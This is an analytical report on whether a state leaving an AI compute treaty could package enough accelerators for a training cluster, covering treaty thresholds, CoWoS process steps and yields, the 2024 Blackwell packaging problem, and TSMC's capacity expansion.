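Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that four set a threshold on training compute. The strictest, a draft by Scher and colleagues, bans training above 10²⁴ operations. A proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues limits a single training run to 10²⁵ operations, and proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre set that limit at 10²⁷. The Miotti proposal also caps a cluster's speed at 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the Aguirre proposal caps it at 10²⁰. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so these caps correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

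The cluster size needed to reach a limit on total operations depends on the training time. In 90 days, an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The 90 days and the 40% are both assumptions, and a state that trained for a year could use about a quarter as many chips.

The need to hide a cluster could limit its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and that satellites can reliably spot data centres larger than that. They do not rule out that an owner who actively conceals a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

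Matching the frontier takes far more. SemiAnalysis described clusters of 100,000 H100s in June 2024, and companies have since planned sites that draw a gigawatt. At the same ratio of power to chips, a gigawatt supports about one million H100-equivalents. The figure is probably higher because newer accelerators do more work per watt.

The next table converts these targets into packaging, using a chip worth 0.8 of an H100 with 14 interposers per wafer and 90% yield.

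| Target | H100-equivalents | Wafers | Per month over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days | 320 | 32 | 5 |
| Run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days | 3,200 | 320 | 53 |
| Speed cap of 10¹⁹, or the smallest site satellites reliably detect | 10,000 | 990 | 165 |
| Speed cap of 10²⁰, or a very large hidden cluster | 100,000 | 9,900 | 1,650 |
| Run of 10²⁷ operations in 90 days | 320,000 | 31,700 | 5,290 |
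| Gigawatt-scale frontier site | 1,000,000 | 99,200 | 16,500 |

Packaging capacity would hardly delay a state that only wanted to cross the lowest limit. A development line could handle thirty-two wafers, and the state could also smuggle or hide a few hundred finished chips. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit deliberately. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit, and they expect better algorithms to make models trained with the same number of operations more capable over time.

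They also point out that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so no row in the table is the correct target. For a breakout that other governments would have to take seriously, 100,000 H100-equivalents is a sensible central case, because a cluster that size could exceed the lower limits within days and a state might still hope to hide it. One million suits a state that wants to compete with today's largest sites, and 10,000 suits one that puts secrecy first.

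### One cluster compared with an industry

Commercial demand is much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that the world's chip designers will use 1.479 million CoWoS wafers in 2026, or about 123,000 a month, including those packaged outside TSMC. The central case of 9,900 wafers is 0.7% of that annual total, or 1.3% of the average monthly volume for six months. A million H100-equivalents would take 6.7% of the year's wafers, or 13% of the monthly volume for six months.

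Forecasts of this demand change quickly. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need 595,000 wafers in 2026. By May 2026, it had raised that forecast to 875,000. Estimates of past use also differ, with Morgan Stanley putting Nvidia's 2025 use at 425,000 wafers, 13% more than Epoch AI's estimate. But errors of this size do not change the comparison for the central case, which would still be around 1% of demand if the world used a third fewer wafers.

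The gap is so large because the industry has to keep supplying many companies at once, while a state breaking out needs only one cluster. The number of chips already in use also reflects how many companies the industry supplies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 200 times the number of packages in the first worked example.

A state could therefore package enough chips for a training cluster with far less capacity than TSMC has, so whether it could rival TSMC is a poor measure of its breakout potential. A plant that starts 2,000 wafers a month would be commercially minor, but it could start all the wafers for the central case in about five months and finish the last ones some weeks later. If a treaty removed 95% of today's packaging capacity, the remaining 5% could still process about 6,000 wafers a month, more than three times the monthly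 rate needed to package the central case over six months.

A state with poor chips would need much more packaging capacity to match the frontier. At 0.25 H100-equivalents per package, a million H100-equivalents would take about 317,000 wafers, or 53,000 a month for six months. That monthly rate is more than TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI estimates at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month.

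## How a 2.5D packaging line works and where it loses chips

Assembly yield depends on about a dozen steps. A fault in an early step wastes one interposer. Once the line has soldered dies to the interposer, a fault can also waste the processors and memory on top, which are worth far more.

The table lists the steps a silicon interposer goes through on a line like TSMC's CoWoS-S, based largely on SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*. The last column shows which kinds of plant already do similar work. A bumping plant puts solder bumps on finished wafers. A fan-out plant embeds dies in a disc of moulding compound and builds fine wiring over them, often for phone chips. "2.5D" marks steps that few other plants perform at the size or precision needed.

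| Step | Goes in | Comes out | Main machines | Who already does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etch vias | Blank 300 mm wafer | Wafer with deep holes | Lithography tool, deep etcher | 2.5D |
| Insulate and fill vias | Wafer with holes | Wafer with copper vias | Deposition, plating and polishing tools | Older chip fab, with new recipes |
| Build wiring | Wafer with vias | Wired interposer wafer | Lithography, etching, plating and polishing tools | Older chip fab, except stitching (2.5D) |
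| Form microbumps | Wired wafer | Wafer ready for dies | Sputtering, lithography and plating tools | Bumping plant |
| Attach dies | Interposer wafer, processors, HBM | Wafer carrying dies | Flip-chip bonder, oven, washer | 2.5D |
| Underfill and mould | Wafer carrying dies | Wafer encased in resin | Dispenser, oven, moulding press, grinder | Fan-out plant |
| Bond to carrier | Moulded wafer, carrier | Stiffened stack | Temporary bonder | Fan-out plant |
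| Thin and expose vias | Stiffened stack | Thin interposer with copper showing | Grinder, polisher, etcher | 2.5D |
| Add larger bumps | Thinned wafer | Wafer with solder bumps | Sputtering, lithography and plating tools | Bumping plant |
| Release and dice | Bumped wafer | Separate modules | Debonder, saw | Fan-out plant |
| Mount on substrate | Module, substrate | Package without a lid | Flip-chip bonder, oven, dispenser | Ordinary packaging plant, at smaller sizes |
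| Attach lid and test | Package, lid | Finished accelerator | Lid-attach machine, tester | Ordinary packaging plant |

One company can cover several of these categories. 盛合晶微, for example, groups bumping, redistribution wiring and vias as "middle-stage" wafer processing, which comes between the fab and final packaging.

### Making the interposer

The line begins with a blank silicon wafer. A lithography tool prints a pattern of small circles in photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, and a deep etcher cuts a hole, or via, at each circle. *Development of 2.5D and 3D IC Fabrication and Assembly Technologies* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2015) describes a test interposer of 27 by 19 mm with 8,615 vias, each 10 µm wide and 100 µm deep. The holes stop partway through the wafer, so the line has to open them from the back later.

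A deposition tool then lines each hole with an insulator and a thin layer of titanium or tantalum, which keeps copper out of the silicon. Another tool adds a film of copper, and a plating bath grows more copper on it until the hole is full. If copper closes the mouth of the hole too early, it traps a void that can break the connection. A gap in the insulator lets current leak into the silicon. Copper also expands about six times as much as silicon when heated, so even a well-filled hole can later crack the silicon around it.

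The line next makes the wiring that connects the dies. It deposits a layer of silicon oxide, etches trenches and small holes into it, fills them with copper and polishes the surface flat. It repeats these steps for each layer of wiring. Chip fabs have made copper wiring this way since the late 1990s, though fabs that still use aluminium would need new tools. A stray particle can cut a wire or join two neighbouring ones.

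SemiAnalysis disputes the common claim that interposers use a 65 nm process, because interposers contain only metal layers and no transistors. A fab converted to make them would therefore leave much of its transistor-making equipment idle, and would probably run short of plating and deep-etching capacity first.

Older fabs have less experience stitching several exposures into one interposer, because an ordinary chip fits in a single exposure. If one exposure is slightly misaligned, wires that cross the seam can become too thin, touch neighbouring wires or fail to meet. TSMC can do this stitching, and SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) also reports stitching interposers of up to about three reticles on a process already in mass production.

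The line finishes the front of the wafer by forming microbumps. It sputters on a thin metal film, prints openings in photoresist, plates copper pillars in the openings and caps them with solder. It then strips the photoresist and etches away the film between the pillars. Bumping plants routinely make coarser versions of these bumps.

SemiAnalysis reports that ASE and its American rival Amkor must get their interposers from a foundry such as UMC. TSMC is now arranging an outside supply too. According to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026), GlobalFoundries announced a five-year, $2 billion agreement in October 2026 to make silicon interposers for TSMC in New York. Production is due to ramp up from the first half of 2028. TSMC evidently expects an ordinary chip fab to manage the interposer steps at commercial quality, although GlobalFoundries has not yet done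 so in volume.

### Attaching processors and memory

The packaging line next attaches processors and HBM, which other factories have already tested, to the interposer wafer. A machine applies flux, a chemical that helps solder stick, and a flip-chip bonder places each die face down on its pads. An oven then melts all the solder at once. A misplaced die connects to the wrong pads or to none, and even a correctly placed die fails if some of its solder bumps do not touch their pads.

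Microbumps leave very little room for unevenness. Gao and colleagues compare them with ordinary solder balls 90 µm wide. A ball must flatten by about 2 µm to form a joint, and can flatten to a height of about 17 µm before it spreads into its neighbour. That leaves a margin of 71 µm to absorb bent dies, uneven bumps and tilt in the bonder. For a microbump 25 µm wide, the margin is only 7 µm. If the bumps are 35 µm tall and their heights vary by 10% either way, that variation alone uses up the margin. The bonders in an ordinary packaging plant may not be accurate enough for this work.

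Checking the bumps beforehand helps but takes time. Gao and colleagues used a low-cost inspection tool that took eight minutes per die to measure 3,900 bumps to within half a micrometre. At that speed, inspecting the 140 dies for a wafer of 14 ten-die packages would take one tool almost 19 hours. Production lines have much faster tools, but a line without them would have to inspect only a sample and accept more failures.

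After soldering, the line washes flux residue out of the narrow gap under each die. In these tests, ultrasonic cleaning caused heavy losses, an in-line washer caused some, and spinning the parts during cleaning caused none.

A dispenser then feeds liquid resin, called underfill, into the gap, and an oven cures (hardens) it. Underfill spreads stress so that the bumps do not crack. It can also trap air bubbles, called voids, especially where uneven gaps between bumps let the resin run ahead along the edge of the die. Gao and colleagues found that curing the resin in a vacuum oven made the voids larger. Ten minutes under vacuum at 90 °C before curing made them smaller, and pulses of pressure during curing eliminated them.

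Because of details like these, a line needs trial runs even after all its machines work. A new team could learn some of the settings from papers or experienced hires, but would have to find the rest by experiment.

Next, a moulding press covers the whole wafer in resin, and a grinder removes the excess from the tops of the dies so that heat can escape. The resin protects the dies and holds them in place, but it contracts more than silicon as it cools, which bends the wafer.

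### Thinning, exposing the vias and dicing

The vias still end inside the silicon. To reach them, the line turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about 100 µm, roughly an eighth of its original thickness. Silicon that thin is brittle and bends easily.

Many lines therefore glue the wafer to a temporary carrier of glass or silicon before grinding, although SemiAnalysis notes that the moulded dies can make the wafer stiff enough to do without one. The glue cannot withstand high temperatures, so a line that uses a carrier has to use insulating materials that form at lower ones. In tests by Gao and colleagues, some of these materials peeled off or cracked, and glue residue on the pads interfered with soldering. They saw no good solution in 2015. The industry has clearly found ways to use carriers despite these problems since then, and 盛合晶微 lists carrier bonding among its methods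 for preventing thin interposers from breaking.

The last few micrometres of silicon need the most care. If the line removes too little, some vias stay buried and don't connect. If it removes too much, it can damage the copper or leave the interposer too weak to handle. 盛合晶微 uses wet polishing for silicon bridges because conventional dry grinding tends to crack the vias inside them.

Once the copper shows, the line insulates the back of the wafer and plates larger solder bumps onto it. Some interposers also need wiring on the back, but Nvidia's A100, a simpler design with one processor and its memory, has wiring only on the front. The line then removes the carrier, sticks the wafer to tape and saws it into modules. A bad cut can chip the edge and start a crack that spreads when the package heats up.

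### Mounting on the substrate

The final assembly steps are similar to those in ordinary packaging, but harder because the module is larger. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per °C, while a typical organic substrate expands by about 15. Suppose a package with the 43 by 58 mm interposer that TSMC tested cools by 200 °C after soldering. If the parts could move freely, the substrate would shrink between the centre and a corner by almost 90 µm more than the silicon would, or about two-thirds of the 130 µm spacing between bumps. The solder holds the parts together, so the package bends instead and the outer joints take most of the stress.

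Bending also causes failures while the solder is still molten. The corner joints stay open if the interposer's edges curl upwards, and the central joints stay open if the edges curl downwards. Gao and colleagues found that a 100 µm thick interposer bent by roughly another 100 µm for each extra micrometre of insulating material. A small error in depositing this material can therefore cause enough bending to exceed the whole 71 µm margin several steps later.

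Larger interposers make this worse. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, by Hou, Lee and colleagues at TSMC, reports that die-attach equipment can handle an interposer 65 mm long, but that mounting on the substrate becomes a bottleneck at 75 to 85 mm. The engineers also warn that flux is harder to clean out from under a large module if its bumps are closer together.

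The line finishes the package with a metal lid or a stiffening ring. A lid spreads heat and needs a heat-conducting layer between it and the dies. A gap in that layer would create a hot spot. A ring leaves the dies uncovered so that a heat sink can touch them directly. Either way, the package must be flat enough to solder to a circuit board.

Testing then finds any packages with failures that went unnoticed earlier. Large accelerators give off so much heat while running that testing them requires special equipment. SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) is developing a test platform for chips that draw up to 1,200 watts.

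### Makers use different orders

The earlier a 2.5D packaging line attaches the processor and memory dies, the more later faults can destroy them. Garrou (2016), in *IFTLE 299 Siliconware’s Ma Discusses Die Stacking Options for 2.5D*, summarises four possible orders for the assembly steps that Siliconware, a Taiwanese packaging company, had compared.

| Order | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
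| Dies on the wafer, then thinning | The moulded dies help support the wafer during thinning | A thinning or bumping fault can destroy the dies |
| Thinning, then dies on the wafer | The line completes both sides of the interposer before it mounts any dies | The thin wafer has to move between two carriers |
| Dies on separate interposers | The line dices finished interposers, mounts dies on each and then attaches the module to a substrate | Thin interposers need careful individual handling |
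| Interposer on the substrate, then dies | The line mounts the bare interposer before any dies | The interposer and substrate often bend in opposite directions, which causes open or shorted joints |

In the CoWoS-S process that SemiAnalysis describes, TSMC mounts the processors and HBM on the interposer before thinning it. The finished chips then go through grinding, exposure of the interposer's vias, and bumping, so this order makes sense only if those steps rarely fail. A less experienced maker might prefer to finish and test its interposers first, even if that meant more handling.

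The order also affects which plants can share the work. Gao and colleagues point out that mounting dies before thinning can require sending the wafer from the fab to a packaging house and back. If the fab finishes the interposers first, the packaging house can do everything else. A state with a suitable fab and a separate packaging company could divide the work that way without putting a whole line in one building.

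CoWoS-L uses a different process because its interposer is mostly moulding compound. Hu and colleagues describe a line that grows copper posts on a carrier wafer, places tested silicon bridges between them, fills the gaps with moulding compound and polishes the surface. The line then adds a wiring layer on the front, mounts and moulds the dies, and makes the wiring and bumps on the back. Most of this process would be familiar to engineers at a fan-out plant. But a fab still has to make the vias and fine wiring in the bridges, and the packaging line has to place the bridges very accurately.

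### How small losses add up

If each attachment succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* attachments in a package succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Nvidia's B200 needs ten attachments because it has two GPU dies and eight HBM stacks, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). The table also shows how many such accelerators a state could make from a stockpile of one million HBM stacks, which would be enough for 125,000 packages if none failed.

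| Success rate per attachment | Packages with all ten good | Accelerators from one million HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 98% | 122,500 |
| 99% | 90% | 113,000 |
| 98% | 82% | 102,000 |
| 95% | 60% | 75,000 |
| 90% | 35% | 44,000 |

A line that gets 19 out of 20 attachments right would lose two packages in five. Reaching 99.8% is hard because each die has so many bumps. One of Gao and colleagues' test dies had 32,098 connections. If a single bad connection ruined the die, at most about one connection in 16 million could fail. Real chips can tolerate a higher failure rate, since many bumps carry power in parallel and losing one may not matter.

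The table covers only the attachments. If moulding, thinning, dicing and substrate mounting each succeeded 99% of the time, they would reduce a 98% yield to 94%. But real faults tend to cluster, which wastes fewer packages than the same number of faults spread evenly. For example, a badly adjusted bonder might ruin several attachments on the same package.

Tests before assembly can screen out bad dies and interposers, but solder joints can only be tested once they are made. By the time a test finds a bad joint, hardened underfill and moulding compound usually surround the dies, and removing one die would probably damage the others. One failed connection to one memory stack can therefore waste two working processors and seven other working stacks. If a wafer carrying 14 such packages cracked during thinning, the line could lose 28 processors and 112 HBM stacks.

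In a commercial plant, this mainly costs money. HBM alone is approaching half the cost of a package that combines it with a GPU, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged CoWoS* (2026). A state that had lost its foreign suppliers might be unable to replace the parts at any price, so it would have good reason to practise on dummy dies before using its stockpile.

### What yield TSMC achieves

TSMC vice president Yuan Li-pen said in May 2026 that yields were above 98% for CoWoS packages with 5.5-reticle interposers (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). In August, Jun He, the vice president in charge of advanced packaging, said yields were consistently above 98% on several customers' AI products and as high as 99% on some (TrendForce, 2026, *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*).

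The news reports do not specify which steps the figure covers, and TSMC has a commercial interest in reporting a high number. If it covers the whole assembly process, even a ten-die package would need an average success rate of at least 99.8% per attachment, with almost no losses elsewhere. The figure is a good guide to what TSMC can do after more than a decade of volume production, but not to what a new line can do.

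Intel's EMIB-T is a more cautious comparison, with a yield of about 90% according to reports mentioned by Chang and Chao. It is a different process, so the gap in yield doesn't measure experience alone. Still, Intel is one of the world's most experienced chipmakers, and a state starting from nothing should probably not plan on a higher yield at first.

Changing suppliers could also reduce a state's yield. He said that customers were buying materials from more suppliers because of shortages, and that differences in how those materials bend and expand made the process harder to control. A state under sanctions would face the same problem with fewer suppliers to choose from. It might have to retune its line each time a substitute resin or substrate behaved differently from the original.

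### The Blackwell problem of 2024

Even TSMC and Nvidia have had serious trouble with a new package. Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 GPU generation, was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L. In early August 2024, the news site The Information reported that design flaws would delay the chips by three months or more (cited in Wong, 2024, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*).

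Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, traced the problem to the package. The GPU dies, silicon bridges, interposer and substrate expanded by different amounts, which could make the package warp. The bridges between the two GPU dies also had to be placed very accurately because they carried 10 terabytes per second. Patel and colleagues relayed rumours that Nvidia had to redesign both the bridges and the GPU's top wiring layers and bumps.

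Nvidia confirmed part of this account. Later that month, it said it had changed the GPU mask to improve production yield, according to Fortune (2024). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chip had needed no functional changes, Quartz reported. In October, Huang said the chip had worked but a design flaw had caused the low yield, and called it "100% Nvidia's fault", according to TechRadar. These statements are consistent with the packaging explanation, since a chip can work on its own and still be badly suited to its package, but they do not confirm the rumoured bridge redesign.

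The fix was fairly quick. TrendForce relayed a Taiwanese report that Nvidia had changed the masks without releasing a complete new design to the fab. According to the report, the revised B200 was expected by late October, and mass production of the GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with a CPU, was expected in December.

Estimates of the delay depend on the product and the original date. TrendForce cited a one-quarter delay to mass shipments of the GB200. The shipping date for servers with 72 GPUs slipped from early November to January and then moved up to early December, according to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*. Patel and colleagues had expected the problem to reduce the number of chips more than it delayed the first shipments.

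Nvidia made what it called "low-yielding Blackwell material" to meet demand and accepted lower profit margins, TechPowerUp reported. Patel and colleagues also described a planned fallback, the B200A, with one processor die and four HBM stacks. That design would fit CoWoS-S or lines at other packaging companies. A state could do the same, accepting a poor yield at first or choosing a smaller package that its line could handle.

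Nvidia could revise its GPU masks because it controlled the design and TSMC was still making the dies. A state working from a hidden stock of finished processors could not alter them, so it would have to solve any mismatch by changing the interposer, the materials or the assembly process.

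## How fast TSMC has expanded CoWoS

TSMC had capacity for about 8,000 CoWoS wafers a month partway through 2023 and will probably have capacity for about 130,000 a month by the end of 2026. No other company has added 2.5D packaging capacity on this scale, so TSMC's expansion is the obvious starting point for estimating how fast a state could build its own lines.

### Year-end capacity

TSMC gives a growth rate for CoWoS capacity but not the number of wafers. In May 2026, it forecast growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. On an October 2025 earnings call, managers declined to tell an analyst how much capacity was planned for 2026, according to VectorShift's summary of the call.

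Estimates of CoWoS capacity come from analysts and equipment suppliers. The longest single series is in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese financial site's copy of a DIGITIMES report. Equipment makers, citing information from TSMC, put monthly capacity at just over 30,000 wafers in 2024, 70,000 in 2025 and more than 130,000 at the end of 2026. They give a target of about 200,000 for 2027, which they consider low. Optimists in the market expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year.

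Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Accelerates Expansion of Advanced Packaging Facilities* relayed a CoWoS capacity figure of 8,000 wafers per month when it was written in 2023, and a plan to reach 11,000 by that December. Wccftech's *TSMC Boosts AI Packaging Capacity To 15,000 Wafers Per Month Says Report* gave the higher figure of 15,000, which probably describes capacity around the turn of 2024.

For later years, TechPowerUp relayed an estimate of 35,000 to 40,000 for 2024, the same range that Epoch AI uses, and a forecast of 80,000 for 2025. Chen and Shen forecast 60,000 for 2025 in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*. Institutional investors expected 120,000 to 140,000 in 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

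The 2028 figure is the least reliable. It comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news story. It also matches the top of the range that optimists already expect for 2027.

The table uses one working figure per year to calculate how much capacity TSMC added. All figures are estimates in wafers per month, and those from 2026 onwards are forecasts.

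| End of year | Published range | Working figure | Added in the year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,000 (partway through 2023) | 8,000 | – | Tom's Hardware |
| 2023 | 11,000–15,000 | 15,000 | 7,000 | Tom's Hardware, Wccftech |
| 2024 | just over 30,000 to 40,000 | 35,000 | 20,000 | 东方财富网, TechPowerUp |
| 2025 | 60,000–80,000 | 70,000 | 35,000 | Chen and Shen, 东方财富网, TechPowerUp |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 130,000 | 60,000 | TrendForce, 东方财富网 |
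| 2027 | 200,000–260,000 | 200,000 | 70,000 | 东方财富网 |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 260,000 | 60,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

The sources agree fairly well, but they are not independent. At least one figure in every row from 2022 to 2027 comes from DIGITIMES and its contacts among equipment makers. The English version of DIGITIMES's story on the 2027 figure, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), attributes the figure to "market chatter".

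TSMC's growth rate of "more than 80%" a year allows a partial check of the analysts' counts. Five years of 80% growth multiplies capacity by 1.8⁵, or about 19, so 200,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 implies about 10,600 at the end of 2022. Steady growth would give 19,000 at the end of 2023, 34,000 in 2024, 62,000 in 2025 and 111,000 in 2026. The analysts' counts are lower than this in 2023 and somewhat higher in 2025 and 2026, which makes sense if the expansion only got going during 2023. If TSMC had just 8,000 at the end of 2022, reaching 200,000 five years later would take 90% growth a year, which still fits TSMC's figure.

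### Growth rates and wafers added

Capacity that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. At 80%, that is 0.693 ÷ 0.588 = 1.18 years, or about 14 months.

This rate doesn't apply to a state with little or no packaging capacity, because a small producer isn't limited to a large producer's percentage growth. Expanding a line from 100 to 2,000 wafers a month is growth of 1,900%, but that increase is only about 3% of the capacity TSMC is adding in 2026. Applying the 80% annual rate would wrongly imply that a state with a development line of 100 wafers a month needs almost five years to reach 1,650 a month, enough to package 100,000 H100-equivalents in six months, and that a state starting from zero could never reach it.

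The number of wafers added is a better measure because it reflects the physical work of expanding. Adding capacity for 1,000 wafers a month takes the same number of bonders, plating baths and trained operators whether the company already has capacity for 1,000 or 100,000. At its 2026 pace, TSMC adds the equivalent of a 2,000-wafer-a-month line every 12 days.

No state leaving a treaty could match that pace, since TSMC had spent three years building up its orders, sites and crews to reach it. The year 2023 is a fairer comparison. TSMC was then a fairly small producer of CoWoS, and it added capacity for between 3,000 and 7,000 wafers a month in well under a year. That would cover the 1,650 a month needed to package 100,000 H100-equivalents in six months. A million would take about 16,500 a month, which is closer to what TSMC added in the whole of 2024. If the state's chips were so poor that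 it needed 53,000 a month, it would have to match most of TSMC's expansion in 2026.

Percentages also give the wrong impression of TSMC's own expansion. On the working figures, growth falls from 133% in 2024 to 100% in 2025, 86% in 2026 and 54% in 2027, but the number of wafers added rises every year.

### How the forecasts moved

In 2023, forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 more than doubled within months. Tom's Hardware reported a plan for 14,500 to 16,600 wafers a month, and its article *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* gave about 20,000. By August, JPMorgan expected 28,000 to 30,000, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023). Later in the year, a Taiwanese newspaper reported that TSMC had raised its target by 20% to 35,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand*.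 The 35,000 figure turned out to be about right.

TSMC's own plans changed just as much. In May 2024, the company announced that it would expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% a year until at least 2026 (Shilov 2024, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*). Growth of 60% a year would take capacity from 15,000 wafers a month in 2023 to about 61,000 at the end of 2026, less than half of what equipment makers now expect. Their forecast implies average growth of about 105% a year over those three years.

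Other forecasts for 2026 also rose. After TSMC bought a display plant in 2024, Chen and Shen's sources expected 70,000 to 80,000. The equipment makers' figure rose from 110,000 to more than 130,000.

TSMC has built more than twice the capacity it planned in 2024, so the plan cannot have been close to the physical limit. TSMC probably based it on how many orders it was willing to count on. For a treaty, a company's published expansion plan is therefore a poor guide to how fast its government could expand the same plants if it ignored demand.

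The forecast of 80,000 for 2025 that TechPowerUp relayed was too high, about 10,000 above the equipment makers' later count. All of these forecasts were also made during a boom, and in a slump they might well have been too high rather than too low.

### What held the expansion back

Floor space was an early problem. TSMC did much of its CoWoS work at Longtan, which mainly produced a different package, InFO (Integrated Fan-Out). In September 2023, TrendForce reported that TSMC had moved some InFO production south, but Longtan was still too cramped, so most CoWoS expansion went to Zhunan. At a plant in Taichung, TSMC first added capacity for mounting modules on substrates and postponed bonding chips to interposers until the following year.

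Equipment was also scarce. Suppliers received urgent orders in 2023, and by October 2024 they had no delivery slots left for 2025, according to TechPowerUp. The display plant that TSMC bought in 2024 provided more room, but TSMC could make little use of it until the machines arrived.

By 2026, TSMC and its suppliers disagreed about whether tools were a constraint. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, because it prepares capacity with toolmakers well in advance. The same month, 东方财富网 reported that equipment makers were complaining that TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its 2027 orders, and that they worried about a price war and late deliveries.

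Both sides have something to gain from their version, since TSMC wants to reassure investors and suppliers want early orders at good prices. Most likely, the tools are available to a buyer who commits early enough, but TSMC sometimes waits to commit.

TSMC was already building about as fast as it could. Crews at almost all of its new plants were working in shifts around the clock, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026).

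Published reports cover staff in much less detail. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC said at its 2026 symposium that it had cut the time from developing a CoWoS process to volume production by 30% compared with earlier generations. Experienced engineers are probably part of the reason. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of them TSMC needed for each new line, or how long it took to train them.

Uncertainty about demand is the limit on TSMC's expansion that matters most for comparison with a state. On the July 2026 call, chief executive C.C. Wei said that customers give TSMC honest but aggressive forecasts, which add up to more than the company believes. TSMC therefore makes its own lower estimate, and checks how far along its customers' data centres are so that chips do not end up in storage. Wei said it does this because the sums are large and the judgement might be wrong.

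By the end of 2025, Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to Chen and Chen's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. Such a large booking makes it less risky for TSMC to build new lines, but it leaves other chip designers competing for the remaining capacity.

### How much work went to other companies

Other packaging companies began expanding soon after TSMC did. In August 2023, TrendForce already described UMC, Amkor and ASE as hurrying to catch up. By December 2025, TSMC's shortage and Nvidia's requirements were gradually pushing orders to outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), according to *TSMC's CoPoS equipment set for mid-2026; overseas suppliers shake up Taiwan firms* (Chen and Chen). By July 2026, the overflow had spread further, to other foundries, assembly and testing companies, and plants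 outside Taiwan, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026).

Estimates of the outside share range from about 14% to 30%:

- The investors that TrendForce cites expected OSAT partners to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, next to 120,000 to 140,000 at TSMC. That is about 30% of the total.
- DIGITIMES's forecast that TSMC will package 85.8% of high-end cloud accelerators in 2027 leaves 14% for everyone else.
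- If TSMC's capacity grew evenly from 70,000 to 130,000 during 2026, it could process about 1.2 million wafers over the year. Morgan Stanley puts world use at 1.479 million, so other companies would handle the remaining 19%.

These are different measures. Capacity at the end of a year is larger than the average over the year, and DIGITIMES counts only the most powerful chips. Some OSATs do only the final assembly on the substrate, and it is unclear whether the investors counted that work as CoWoS capacity. A share of about a fifth seems reasonable for 2026.

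Even the low end is many times what one cluster needs. A growing number of companies in several countries now know how to do at least part of the work, which weakens Koopmanschap and Barten's argument that inspectors could concentrate on TSMC.

ASE and Amkor depend on foundries for their silicon interposers and work on designs that customers and TSMC have already proved, so the spread of this work to them does not show that a newcomer could do all of it alone.

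### How tight supply was at the end of 2026

The shortage began in 2023, when Nvidia could not get enough GPUs packaged. That September, Tom's Hardware reported that it might last 18 months. It has lasted more than three years, even though TSMC has expanded much faster than people expected at the time. According to TechPowerUp, TSMC said in October 2024 that it would double capacity in both 2024 and 2025, and correctly predicted that demand would still exceed supply.

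Larger packages explain part of this. By analysts' counts, an interposer wafer holds 27 of Nvidia's H200s but only eight of its newer Rubin GPUs. Using all of its capacity, TSMC could have packaged about 400,000 H200s a month at the end of 2023, and could package about a million Rubins a month at the end of 2026. Capacity in wafers has grown almost ninefold, but the number of packages has grown only 2.6-fold. Each Rubin is much faster than an H200, so computing power has grown more than the number of packages.

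In June 2026, investors thought demand exceeded supply by about 20% and expected the gap to narrow to about 10% by the end of the year. TrendForce's analysts expected the severe shortage to begin easing in 2027, as TSMC expanded its capacity by more than 60% and other companies took on more orders.

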